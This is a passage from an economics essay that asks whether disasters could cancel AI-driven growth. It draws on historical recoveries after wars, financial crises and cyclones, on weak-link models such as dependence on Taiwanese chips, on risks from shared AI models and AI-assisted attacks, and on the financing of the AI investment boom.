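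The shocks can shift the timing of growth by thousands of years, but they almost never prevent it. Among 20 simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BCE, one takes off by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE. When the model starts from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

That tiny probability is little evidence about catastrophes, because the model hardly allows for any. Its shocks are continuous fluctuations, and the values in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the essay, imply that the typical yearly shock in 2019 was about 10% of output. Losing half of world output in one year would be a deviation more than seven times that size, which is practically impossible in the model, though a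 nuclear war could cause it in an afternoon. Roodman chose this form for the shocks partly because it keeps the equations solvable, and warns that it may overstate or understate how random history has been.

The model also fits recent decades poorly. It implies that world output should have grown by about 7% in 2019, but it grew by 2.9%. Growth in the 19th century was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier. Roodman reads the result as a sign that human development is unstable and could go sharply up or down, and he does not take the date of 2047 literally.

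### Does fast growth make every survivable disaster minor?

Fast growth might make up for even large disasters. At 30% a year, the extra growth offsets a 90% loss in about eight years, and at higher rates the time shrinks towards zero. An AI workforce may also be easier to replace than a human one, since children take two decades to grow up. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of hardware and electricity for an AI that does one person's work at roughly $15,000, and calculate that an economy saving a fifth of its output could then grow by 30% a year just by adding such workers.

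Even on these terms, "minor" understates what people would live through. After a 90% loss, an economy growing by 10% a year needs 23 years to regain its old peak, which is more than half a working life. Erdil and Besiroglu sensibly exclude such rebounds from their definition of explosive growth by requiring output to exceed 130% of its previous peak.

The argument also assumes that disasters arrive at the same rate however fast the economy grows. If they come from new technology, it may make more sense to count them per doubling of output than per year. Suppose each doubling requires a new generation of AI, and each generation brings on average one disaster that halves output. Long-run growth is then zero, whether a doubling takes 35 years or two, because faster growth brings the disasters closer together by the same factor. If each disaster destroys 90% of output, one for every tenfold rise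 in output is enough to cancel growth.

Large gains would still be possible if danger rose more slowly with growth. Growiec and Prettner consider an extinction hazard that rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles. The same pattern could apply to disasters that people survive. Suppose the hazard rate of a 90% loss starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point with each doubling. An economy that grows at a rate of 10% between disasters would on average stop growing at about 400 times its starting size, and one that grows at 2% would stop at about three times. Faster growth would be well worth having in this example, although it would not continue forever.

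Precautions could weaken the link between growth and disaster damage, but they may have to keep growing with the economy. Ikefuji and Horii (2010) study an economy in which a polluting input, such as fossil fuel, makes natural disasters destroy more capital (*Natural Disasters in a Two-Sector Model of Endogenous Growth*). In their model, growth lasts only if the tax on that input keeps rising, but raising it too quickly lowers long-run growth, so the best policy raises it at an intermediate rate.

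Damage may also rise with technology. If a disaster takes away whatever AI has added, for instance because people can no longer do the tasks that machines took over, the economies that gained the most from AI would lose the most. Roodman simulates a similar case in which economic activity depletes natural resources. The economy takes off, resources plunge, and output falls to zero. As Roodman points out, people would presumably change course before that happened, but the simulation doesn't include that response.

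Finally, an economy that falls too far may be unable to start growing again. A self-accelerating economy with depreciation has a minimum scale, below which it loses capital and knowledge faster than it can replace them. In one of Roodman's simulations without random shocks, an economy takes off around 1800. In another, where every input except population starts 0.3% lower, it decays forever.

In the model fitted to history, an economy needs output of at least $69 million a year to grow, which is what about 170,000 people would produce at subsistence level. World output would have to fall by 99.9999% to reach that minimum. But the estimate is very imprecise, and it applies to a world that could restart with stone tools and farming. AI needs chip factories and power grids, which a much smaller economy might be unable to rebuild. The minimum for AI-driven growth could therefore be far higher,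 and an economy that fell between the two minimums would keep growing but lose the acceleration.

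## Have economies regained their old path after past disasters?

Over the past 150 years, economies have nearly always started growing again after a disaster, but many did not return to their old path. The best available estimate is that people eventually regained about half of what they lost in the worst disasters. Bombed cities in Japan and West Germany recovered almost completely, but the losses from banking crises and tropical cyclones remained ten or twenty years later.

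### The largest falls since 1870

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, searched long national records for every fall of at least 10% from peak to trough. They found 152 in GDP per person across 36 countries, and 95 in consumer spending per person across 24. A country's chance of entering one was about 3.5% a year. The average fall was 21–22% and lasted three and a half years. The deepest came during the Second World War, when output per person fell by 74% in Germany, 66% in Greece and 50% in Japan. In the Great Depression, output per person fell by 29% in the United States.

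Marketplace (2009) reported a later version of the count, which attributes 13 of 158 depressions to the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 and ranks it as the fourth-worst economic event since 1870. The pandemic overlapped with the end of the First World War, so their economic effects are hard to separate.

Some of these falls were brief or were errors in old statistics. When Barro and Ursúa smoothed the data to leave only the more persistent declines, the number of falls in GDP dropped from 152 to 70. They also describe a simple test of whether a country returned to its old path. On a logarithmic graph, where steady growth is a straight line, a ruler laid along the country's output before 1914 should also line up with its output after 1950. The United States passes this test, but almost no other country does.

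But a country can also miss its old path by ending up above it. In the 21 rich countries in the sample, output per person grew by an average of 1.4% a year from 1870 to 1913, by about the same from 1914 to 1947, despite two world wars and a depression, and by 2.9% from 1948 to 2006. By 2006, output per person was typically more than twice what the pre-1914 growth rate would have produced.

Measuring how much of a typical loss is recovered requires separating the recovery from the trend. Early models of economic disasters skipped this step by treating every loss as permanent, a simplification that Gourio (2007) questioned in *Disasters and Recoveries*. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010) then estimated the temporary and permanent parts of losses in 24 countries, using consumption data that start between 1890 and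 1914. In their model, a disaster can push consumption below its potential level, a gap that closes with time, and can also permanently lower the potential level itself.

In the study's average disaster, consumption falls about 30% over six years and then recovers roughly half of that loss, ending up about 15% below where it would have been without the disaster. Lasting losses vary very widely. The Second World War left a lasting loss of about 7% in France, the Great Depression left one of 14% in the United States, and the Second World War and the Korean War together left one of 48% in South Korea.

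These figures give a rough idea of how much disasters have slowed growth. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that a country has a 2.8% chance of entering a disaster each year. In the formula for repeated disasters, a 2.8% yearly chance of permanently losing 15% lowers average growth by a little under half a percentage point, which historical growth rates already reflect. AI would have to add disasters that lower growth by about 18 times that amount to cancel a rise in growth from 2% to 10%, but only by about the same amount to cancel a rise to 2.5%.

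The estimate that half the loss comes back could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because it is based on consumption, which governments hold down in wartime to pay for the military. British consumer spending fell by 17% in each world war while output rose slightly, so part of the later recovery in spending came from lifting wartime restrictions.

That estimate may be too low because Nakamura and colleagues let each country's trend growth change in 1946 and again in 1973, so their model counts the boom after the Second World War mostly as a new trend rather than as recovery. South Korea, for example, had a "permanent" loss of 48%, but its output per person grew by an average of 3.5% a year from 1911 to 2006, faster than in any of the rich countries in Barro and Ursúa's sample. Whether South Korea recovered depends on whether one thinks the boom would have happened without the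 wars.

### Bombed cities and post-war booms

The best evidence of full recovery comes from Japan. Allied bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, and some cities lost half their population as people died or fled. About 80% of the larger cities were hardly touched. In 2002, the economists Davis and Weinstein compared them with the bombed cities, using population data from 303 cities in all. According to the Broadstreet blog post *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, they found that populations returned to their pre-war trends in about two decades.

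After adjusting for each city's prewar growth rate, bombed cities had recovered about three quarters of their relative loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government reconstruction spending explains little of this recovery. The populations of the most heavily damaged cities grew by 55–96% between 1947 and 1960, and the spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

A follow-up by Davis and Weinstein looked at eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities. A typical city regained its share of the country's manufacturing and even the particular industries it had before. In Hiroshima, the atomic bomb killed at least a fifth of the population and flattened the centre. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* uses newly digitised records to show that the pattern of economic activity within the city returned to its pre-war state within five years. The best explanation is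 that people wanted to be near other people and businesses, and expected others to return to the centre too.

These studies compare Japanese cities with one another, so every city could have regained its old rank even if the war had left all of Japan permanently poorer. National figures also point to recovery. German output per person had fallen by 74%, so it had to rise almost fourfold to reach its old peak. Germany and Japan both reached their old peaks before the end of the 1950s. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person grew by about 5% a year in West Germany and 8% in Japan between 1950 and 1973.

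From 1870 to 2006, average growth was 2.1% a year in Germany and 2.8% in Japan, according to Barro and Ursúa. In Britain and Switzerland, where output never fell by as much as a fifth, it was 1.6% and 1.5%. Germany and Japan were also adopting technology that the United States already had, and Japan had more to gain from catching up because it had started out poorer than Britain. Their faster growth therefore doesn't show that destruction helped.

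### Losses that stayed

Economies seem to recover less well from banking crises, which destroy no buildings, than Japan did from bombing. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, traced output after different kinds of crisis in a large set of rich and poor countries. They found no significant rebound after financial crises and some political ones. Hsiang and Jina summarise the losses ten years later as 4% for a currency crisis and 7.5% for a banking crisis. Cerra and Saxena put them at 5% and 10% in their own later account. Cerra and Saxena (2017) extended the finding to all types of recession.

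Economies have fared very differently after banking crises, which an average can hide. Mexico outgrew its earlier trend after its 1994 crisis, and Turkey eventually returned to its trend after 2000. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 suffered losses in the level of output, while Japan suffered a loss in its growth rate after its crisis in the 1990s.

Estimates of these losses also depend on where output was expected to go without the crisis. Cerra and Saxena found that forecasts were too optimistic before financial crises. If an unsustainable boom had raised output before the crash, projecting that boom forward exaggerates the loss. Weak economies may also be more likely to have crises, though Cerra and Saxena report that their results for financial crises hold up under different assumptions about this.

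Their results for civil wars were less reliable. Their 2008 paper found a partial rebound, and Hsiang and Jina give the remaining loss as 3%, which made civil wars look like one of the mildest types of crisis in the study. A published comment, also called *Growth Dynamics*, objected that the paper had coded the wars wrongly. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduces output by 18%, more than any other type of crisis in the study.

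The newest study of wars gives a figure between the two. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied conflicts from 1946 to 2024. In countries where the fighting took place, output fell by about 3% initially and was about 7% lower within five years. The losses persisted after a decade. This average includes conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, which may be why it is so far below 18%.

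Economies hit by tropical cyclones did not rebound within twenty years, although natural disasters mostly destroy physical things and so might seem closer to the bombing of Japan. Hsiang and Jina compared each country's growth before and after it was exposed to cyclones between 1950 and 2008, and found that the storms slowed growth slightly for about fifteen years. They reconstructed wind speeds from weather data instead of relying, as earlier researchers had, on government damage reports, whose quality varies with a country's wealth and politics. Rich and poor countries both suffered, and countries with little experience of cyclones lost more.

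| Event | Lasting loss | Measured after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency crisis | 4% | 10 years | Cerra and Saxena |
| Banking crisis | 7.5% | 10 years | Cerra and Saxena |
| Armed conflict | 7% | 5 years | Balima and colleagues |
| Cyclone exposure, 90th percentile | 7.4% | 20 years | Hsiang and Jina |
| Cyclone exposure, 99th percentile | 14.9% | 20 years | Hsiang and Jina |
| Average consumption disaster | about 15% | long run | Nakamura and colleagues |

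The cyclone estimates give an odd result when added up over many storms. Hsiang and Jina calculate that cyclones should have made yearly growth in China and the Philippines differ by 6.2 percentage points. The actual difference was 5.6 points, so cyclones would explain more than all of it, and China's economic reforms would explain none. Hsiang and Jina advise caution about these simulations. The absence of a quick rebound looks more certain than the exact size of the loss.

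### The 2008 crisis and Covid-19

The two most recent global shocks ended differently in the United States. Barnichon and colleagues found that output was still well below its earlier trend a decade after the 2008 crisis. Cerra and Saxena point out that other countries had similar slumps after their own crises, which counts against explanations specific to the United States, such as an ageing population. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a blog post on their work, describes the lasting damage as much smaller than its author had feared six years earlier, but much bigger than zero.

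Covid-19 caused a sharper fall and, at least in the United States, a fuller recovery. The IMF estimated in October 2023 that American output was already above the path forecast before the pandemic, while output in the euro area, China and most poorer countries was still below it. The pandemic closed factories and shops without destroying them, and it did not cause a banking crisis. Rich governments also spent heavily to keep firms and households solvent, which most poorer ones could not afford. The American recovery fits the idea that damage to finance lasts longer than an interruption to work, but two events in one country are weak evidence.

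### Why some damage lasts longer

The usual explanation, which extends the logic of the Solow model, is that people can replace buildings and machines quickly if their knowledge, skills and institutions survive. Germany offers a rough test because bombing destroyed cities in both halves of the country. According to a 2004 study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, as described by Broadstreet, city populations recovered in West Germany much as they did in Japan but followed a different course in East Germany. East Germany's postwar planned economy gave people and firms less freedom to move to where they were most productive. But East Germany also lost factories to Soviet dismantling and workers to the West, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of institutions.

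Civil wars suggest that survivors also need a reason to rebuild. Balima and colleagues find that where peace lasts, output rebounds only modestly, mostly because people go back to work. Capital and productivity stay low, although the Solow model predicts an investment boom, probably because people fear another war. About 40% of countries relapse into conflict within five years, a risk that would deter most people from building a factory.

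Financial crises can reduce investment without destroying anything, because firms that cannot borrow delay buying equipment and doing research. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that lost research time and damaged institutions could explain the permanent part of a disaster's economic losses, and that ruined buildings and a weakened financial system contribute to the temporary part. Cerra and Saxena's results are hard to reconcile with treating the financial damage as temporary.

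The usual explanation fits cyclones even less well. They destroy mostly physical things and leave skills and institutions in place, yet the losses remain. One possible reason is that families rebuild their houses with money that would otherwise have gone into productive investment. People in Japan also had to rebuild their homes, but the bombing stopped in 1945, whereas a country in the path of cyclones can expect another one. Rebuilding may therefore depend less on what was destroyed than on whether people expect the danger to be over.

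This matters for AI because the effects of the same physical damage could depend on whether investors expect it to happen again. They would probably replace data centres destroyed in an accident that everyone thought could not recur. But if the cause were a model that criminals could still download, investors would have to allow for another attack, as they allow for renewed war in a country with a fragile peace.

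### What the record cannot show

No disaster since 1870 has brought down every modern economy at once. The United States came through even the Second World War undamaged, and its output rose during the fighting. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that a given country had a 62% chance of being drawn into a worldwide disaster, so more than a third stayed out. Damaged countries could then buy machines from the countries that had escaped, copy their technology and sell goods to them. In the conflicts since 1946, trading partners and neighbours lost about 1% of output or less, and the loss faded within a few years. After a disaster that struck every country equally, there would be no undamaged economies to help the others recover.

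There are also far fewer independent cases than there appear to be, because most of the national disasters that Nakamura and colleagues identify took place during the two world wars and the Great Depression. A fourth event of a different kind could change the averages a great deal.

The worst disasters are the most likely to be missing from the data. Collapsing governments seldom publish good statistics, and Barro and Ursúa had to leave Malaysia and Singapore out of their main sample because they lacked figures for the Second World War. They warn that including such incomplete records would make disasters seem rarer than they were. Human extinction could never appear in the record, because nobody would be left to record it. The survival of every economy in the data is therefore no evidence that the next disaster will be survivable.

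There is also little evidence on disasters in very fast-growing economies. South Korea was growing rapidly before its 1997 financial crisis, and afterwards it kept growing without regaining the lost output. But it was catching up by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. An AI economy growing by 10% a year would have to invent most of the technology it used, so a disaster that slowed invention could do it more lasting harm.

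None of these disasters made people forget how to produce the goods they used to make. Many German engineers and Japanese factory workers died, but many others with the same skills survived, as did technical books. If machines took over those skills and people stopped learning them, a disaster that destroyed the machines could destroy the knowledge too, and the recoveries after 1945 would be a poor guide to what followed.

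## Could damage to one part stop the whole AI economy?

Damage to one part could stop much of an AI economy if it hits most of that part at once and nothing else can do the part's work. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, comes closest to meeting both conditions today. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that such a war would reduce world output by almost a tenth in the first year. AI itself could also cause damage, through engineered diseases or attacks on computer networks, but there is little evidence about how likely that is.

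### Why harm may come sooner than growth

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because an O-ring, a doughnut-shaped rubber seal between two parts, had become brittle in record cold and leaked. The seal cost about $25, but better engines or computers could not have made up for its failure. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, which multiplies the quality of every task in production. If each of 20 tasks has a 99% chance of success, the whole project has an 82% chance. If one task is certain to fail, the project will fail however well the other 19 are done.

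Jones uses this idea to argue that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its harms. In a June 2026 interview for Stanford's business school (McDowell 2026), he imagines a chain of 20 links. Making 17 of them infinitely strong still leaves the chain only as strong as the other three, but breaking any one link makes the chain useless. Similarly, AI has to automate nearly every task before growth speeds up much, but the failure of a single essential task is enough to cause a disaster.

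Jones at first found his own growth simulations reassuring. He thought that if weak links delayed AI's economic effects by 20 or 30 years, they might delay its dangerous uses too. He then realised that AI could cause harm before the last weak link was fixed, and he says he is now probably more worried than he was a year earlier.

Most of the economy is less fragile than a single chain. If one bank's computers fail, customers can often pay from an account at another bank, and if one shop closes, others stay open. The damage from a failure depends on how easily something else can take over, which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures.

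### What a small part can be worth

For an economy with two tasks, the production function is

Y = (s · x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) · z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, x and z are the amounts of the two tasks, and s is the first task's share of total cost today. Y, x and z all equal 1 today. When σ is below 1, the exponent on x and z is negative, so the first term vanishes as x grows without limit, and output stays finite. As x approaches zero, that term grows without limit and output falls towards zero.

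Jones and Tonetti apply this logic to software, which makes up about 2% of US output. If σ is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (0.02/x + 0.98)

Unlimited software would raise output to 1/0.98, a gain of 2%. If the economy lost 90% of its software, x would be 0.1 in the same equation, and output would fall 15%, to 1/1.18.

| Change in software | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 |
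|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes unlimited | +0.9% | +2.0% | No limit |
| Doubles | +0.7% | +1.0% | +1.4% |
| Halves | −3.3% | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Falls by 90% | −51% | −15% | −4.5% |
| Falls by 99% | −95% | −66% | −8.8% |

Jones's chain follows the same pattern. With 20 equally costly tasks and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, making 17 tasks unlimited would multiply total output by 2.3, while cutting one task by 90% would reduce total output by 65%.

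The size of a large loss therefore depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3, partly because that is the average in a review of studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Two newer studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates are all upper limits for σ in Jones and Tonetti's model, because firms can also automate more tasks when wages rise. σ may be even lower in the first days after a disaster, before anyone has had time to adjust.

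A common shortcut for estimating the effect of such shocks is to multiply the size of the shock by the industry's share of sales. This rule, known as Hulten's theorem, works for small shocks, but it implies that losing 90% of software would lower output by only 1.8%. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* points out that electricity production has the same sales share in the United States as Walmart, roughly 3%, though losing electricity would surely be worse. In the formula above, losing 90% of electricity would lower output by 21% if σ were 0.5. Losing 90% of Walmart would lower it by about 3% if σ were 5, a high value that reflects how easily people can shop elsewhere.

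The oil shocks of the 1970s suggest that this matters in practice. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) found that going beyond the simple rule almost tripled the shocks' estimated effect on world output.

A part of the economy may also earn a small share of income because it is plentiful. Computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti, even as computing power grew enormously. This abundance gives some protection against losses. If an economy had 100 times as much software as today and nothing else had changed, losing 90% of it would lower output by only 0.2%, because ten times today's amount would remain. An economy with spare AI capacity could therefore cope with many separate failures, but would still be vulnerable to a fault that disabled every system at once.

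### Chips from Taiwan and machines from ASML

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that do a computer's calculations. Its largest chip maker, TSMC, earns 70% of the world's revenue from making chips to order. Bloomberg Economics modelled a year-long war over the island between the United States and China, and estimated a first-year loss of $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output. Output would fall by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea. For Taiwan itself, Bloomberg Economics assumed a 40% fall, based on other modern wars.

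The estimate treats chips as a "golden screw", a part without which production stops. Output in industries that use chips falls in line with chip supply, as if σ were zero. Outside China, production of advanced electronics falls by 75% and production in other chip-using industries by 65%. These industries make up only 5.3% of world output, but their suppliers lose business too. The 9.6% loss also includes the effects of lost trade and falling share prices. If all production that depends on chips stopped, the total loss would exceed 15%.

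Bloomberg's estimate could be too low, because it leaves out Chinese export bans on critical minerals and assumes that nobody uses nuclear weapons. A crash in AI investment, discussed in the next section, could also increase the losses, while stockpiles of chips could reduce them. Bloomberg thinks a war is unlikely for now but that the risk is rising. *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), a policy note from the bank MUFG, reported Bloomberg's earlier estimates of about $10 trillion for a war and $5 trillion for a blockade, which have hardly changed since.

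Losing Taiwan's factories would slow the growth of AI without shutting it down, since the chips already in data centres would keep working. Suppose the world's stock of advanced chips would otherwise double within a year. With 62% fewer new chips, it would grow by 38% instead (ignoring chips that wear out), leaving 31% fewer chips than planned at the end of the year.

Replacing the factories would require lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML, whose machines are among Jones's examples of weak links, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that chip makers use for the most advanced chips. If ASML's factories stopped, chip makers could keep using the machines they had, but they couldn't expand, and eventually they would run short of spare parts. A short interruption might therefore do little harm to the wider economy. Losing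 both ASML and Taiwan would be much worse than losing either alone, because chip makers couldn't get the new machines they needed to rebuild Taiwan's capacity elsewhere.

### Data centres, electricity and shared models

A fire or an earthquake at a single data centre, even a very large one, is unlikely to cause an economic catastrophe. Suppose 20 equally large data centres did all of an economy's computing, and computing had the 3% share that Jones and Tonetti report for computers. With σ at 0.5, losing one of them would lower output by less than 0.2%. The loss might be smaller, since software can run at other sites if they have spare capacity. Losing ten would lower output by about 3%, and losing 18 by about 21%.

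Stopping the whole AI economy would need a common cause, and a failure of the electricity grid is an obvious candidate. A long, widespread blackout would shut down data centres once their backup generators ran out of fuel, and many of the factories and offices that relied on those data centres would shut down too. Growth in AI could also use up the grid's spare capacity, leaving little to fall back on if a power station or major transmission line failed.

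Sharing AI models creates a similar risk. Suppose 100 firms each use a different model, and every model has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one firm is affected each year, and all 100 are almost never affected at once. If they all use the same model, the average is still one firm a year, but about once a century a failure hits all 100 together. In an essay on cyber risk for the Hoover Institution, the security expert Geer argues more generally that hidden connections between systems make extreme losses more likely.

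If every AI system failed at once, the economic loss would depend on how much AI the economy used and how well people could manage without it. The table applies the formula to Korinek and colleagues' estimate of AI use in mid-2026 and their three scenarios for 2030, with σ set to 0.5, the value they use. The calculation treats a task's share of all tasks as its share of cost, which is a simplification.

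| Tasks done with AI | Fall in output if people manage half the usual work on those tasks | Fall in output if they manage a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (mid-2026) | 1.4% | 5% |
| 4% (modest scenario) | 4% | 14% |
| 12% (substantial scenario) | 11% | 32% |
| 30% (extreme scenario) | 23% | 55% |

These losses last only as long as the failure does. A 23% fall lasting one week would reduce a year's output by about 0.4%. The losses in the last column become more likely the longer people go without practising the tasks that AI has taken over.

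*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) offers a formula for how automation raises the expected loss:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that a system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that the failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. More automation raises the expected loss only by making a failure more likely to cause harm. If a 1% rise in automation makes harm after a failure 1.5% more likely, a 10% rise adds about 15% to the expected loss.

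The formula treats severity as constant, which is reasonable for a single machine but probably not for a whole economy. In the first column of losses above, the same failure does twice as much damage in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one.

### Cyberattacks and engineered disease

Jones thinks AI may already be able to hack computers as well as the best human. In the interview with McDowell, he bases this on Mythos, a model from Anthropic. He expects AI to match the best software engineers at everything they do on a computer within five years, if it doesn't already. His main fears are attacks on the electricity grid and on the financial system, such as one that sets a large bank's balances to zero. This is an economist's judgement of what AI can do, and he doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is or how much it would cost.

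A catastrophic attack also requires more than breaking into a computer, so attackers have weak links too. If an attack takes ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time. If AI raises the chance at every step to 95%, it succeeds 60% of the time. But if AI makes nine steps certain and leaves one at 5%, the attack succeeds only 5% of the time. Jones is therefore right that a single failure in the target is enough to cause harm, but an attacker may have to complete many steps to cause that failure.

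Engineered disease raises the same question. Jones concedes that an attacker might need a laboratory and that most attempts would probably fail, but he argues that an attacker could try many times. If each of a hundred independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But the attempts might not be independent. If the same problem, such as a lack of practical skill, could make them all fail, a hundred attempts would be little more likely to produce a success than one.

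The available evidence on AI and biological attacks is mostly old. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the research organisation RAND and published in 2024, in which teams played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Access to an AI model made little difference to how viable their plans were. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about the risk today. The small number of deaths from past bioterrorism is also weak evidence about what attackers could do with better help.

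### Insurance methods for disasters that have not happened

An insurer that counted only past AI catastrophes would put the risk at about zero. Carpenter and colleagues call judging future risks only by past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Repeating this process would put at least a rough price on some disasters that nobody has yet imagined.

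US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive attack on Atlanta, including damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues argue that such exercises can also reduce exaggerated fears, because a detailed story shows how many things would have to go wrong.

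The simplest version of their model adds up the costs of disasters that arrive at random:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of disasters so far, and each Z is the cost of one disaster. The expected loss per year is the hazard rate times the average cost. If a disaster as costly as Bloomberg's war had a 1-in-200 chance each year, the expected loss would be 0.048% of world output, or $53 billion a year.

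Adding a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of a disaster that destroyed 90% of output would almost double the expected loss, even though someone who lived 80 years would have only about a 4% chance of seeing one. The estimated average loss therefore depends heavily on the rarest events, which underwriters know least about. Better scenarios might narrow the range of plausible estimates, but underwriters still wouldn't know how often these events happen.

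Even without a good estimate of how often disasters will happen, we can calculate how often they would have to happen to cancel the gains from AI. If the world never recovered the 9.6% of output lost in Bloomberg's war scenario, AI would have to add a disaster of that size every 15 months to cancel a rise in annual growth from 2% to 10%. If growth rose only to 2.5%, an added disaster every 20 years would be enough. Disasters of this size are therefore a serious threat to a modest acceleration, but canceling a very fast one would take much larger disasters or ones that stopped growth itself.

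### Can AI also defend and repair?

An AI system that can find faults in software can also help fix them. Jones notes in his slides that the Anthropic model Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam, and both defenders and attackers can use that skill. But someone also has to test each fix and install it on every vulnerable machine, while an attacker may need only one machine that still has the fault. So although the exam result is good evidence that AI can speed up repairs, it is weak evidence that defenders will win.

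AI could help against disease too. Jones and Tonetti mention AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein shapes, as an example of AI automating part of research. But a new vaccine still has to pass trials and reach people, and such weak links could slow the defence against a new disease just as they slow growth.

The evidence for substitution is stronger, at least for chips. In Bloomberg's war scenario, global smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80%, but revenue from personal computers falls by only 30% to 40%, partly because Intel already makes more than 70% of their processors. Bloomberg also estimates that a loss of Taiwanese chips would put up to 1.9 million German vehicles at risk in 2026 but only about 1 million in 2030, as companies build more advanced chip factories in the United States and Europe.

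The formula also shows how much moving workers and equipment could help. The earlier table assumed that everyone stayed in their old jobs after the economy lost 90% of its software. If making software instead became ten times harder, but people and equipment could move into it freely, output would fall by 8% rather than 15% with σ at 0.5, and by 10% rather than 51% with σ at 0.3. In practice, people need time to learn new work, so the loss would start near the larger figure and shrink towards the smaller one.

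AI workers could shorten that delay, since a company can copy a model and give it a new task much faster than it can retrain a person. But this helps only if the models used for repairs are still working. If they run on the same chips and power supply as the systems that failed, or share the same fault, they may fail at the same time.

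## Could a financial crash or a public backlash end the acceleration?

A financial crash would probably delay AI-driven growth by some years without ending it. A public backlash could hold it back for decades, at least in the countries where it took hold. Either could slow growth without damaging any data centres, because growth also depends on investors who keep paying for new chips and on governments that let people use AI.

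### What the investment boom assumes

Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) pay for most AI infrastructure. Their capital expenditure (spending on lasting things such as buildings and chips) rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts it at $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure would equal 3.4% of US GDP, more than twice the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest spenders alone now plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from $690 billion in the first paper, which appeared in June.

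Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to become for this spending to pay off. In their model, the AI sector's productivity occasionally jumps, which they call a rare boom, and the amount of capital worth owning rises by the same factor. They assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Spending of $155 billion a year would therefore have maintained a stock of $620 billion before the boom. From 2024 to 2027 the companies are on course to spend $2,452 billion, which has to pay for a larger stock and also replace a quarter of it every year. The jump that justifies this is

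(2,452 / 620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

The AI sector must therefore become about 2.7 times as productive as it was, or the investment loses money. For individual companies, the multiple ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

The scenarios to 2030 start from this first boom and add a 50% chance of another in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI investment per year afterwards |
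|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

These probabilities don't measure the risk of a crash. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and productivity in their model can jump up but never down. In all three scenarios, the first boom is real. They discuss the possibility of a bubble outside the scenarios. In slides on the paper, they describe the alternative to a productivity boom as the largest misallocation of capital in history.

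Investment could collapse even if AI works. In the moderate scenario, spending falls by 60% from its 2027 level because companies that have finished building only need to replace what wears out. Chip makers and builders would lose most of their orders, and those who lent to them expecting further growth could lose their money. The wait for another boom might also be long. Wachter and Wachter put the chance of one at about 4% a year after 2030, which leaves a 44% chance of none in the following 20 years.

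### How a crash could spread

Large technology companies used to pay for their data centres from their earnings. In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. A year earlier they had a surplus of $36.4 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027 and fall $163 billion short.

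They fill the gap by borrowing. Their share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, rose from under 1% to 10% in two years, according to an IMF blog post described in ETV Bharat's *AI Boom Could Trigger Sharp Equity Market Correction* (2026).

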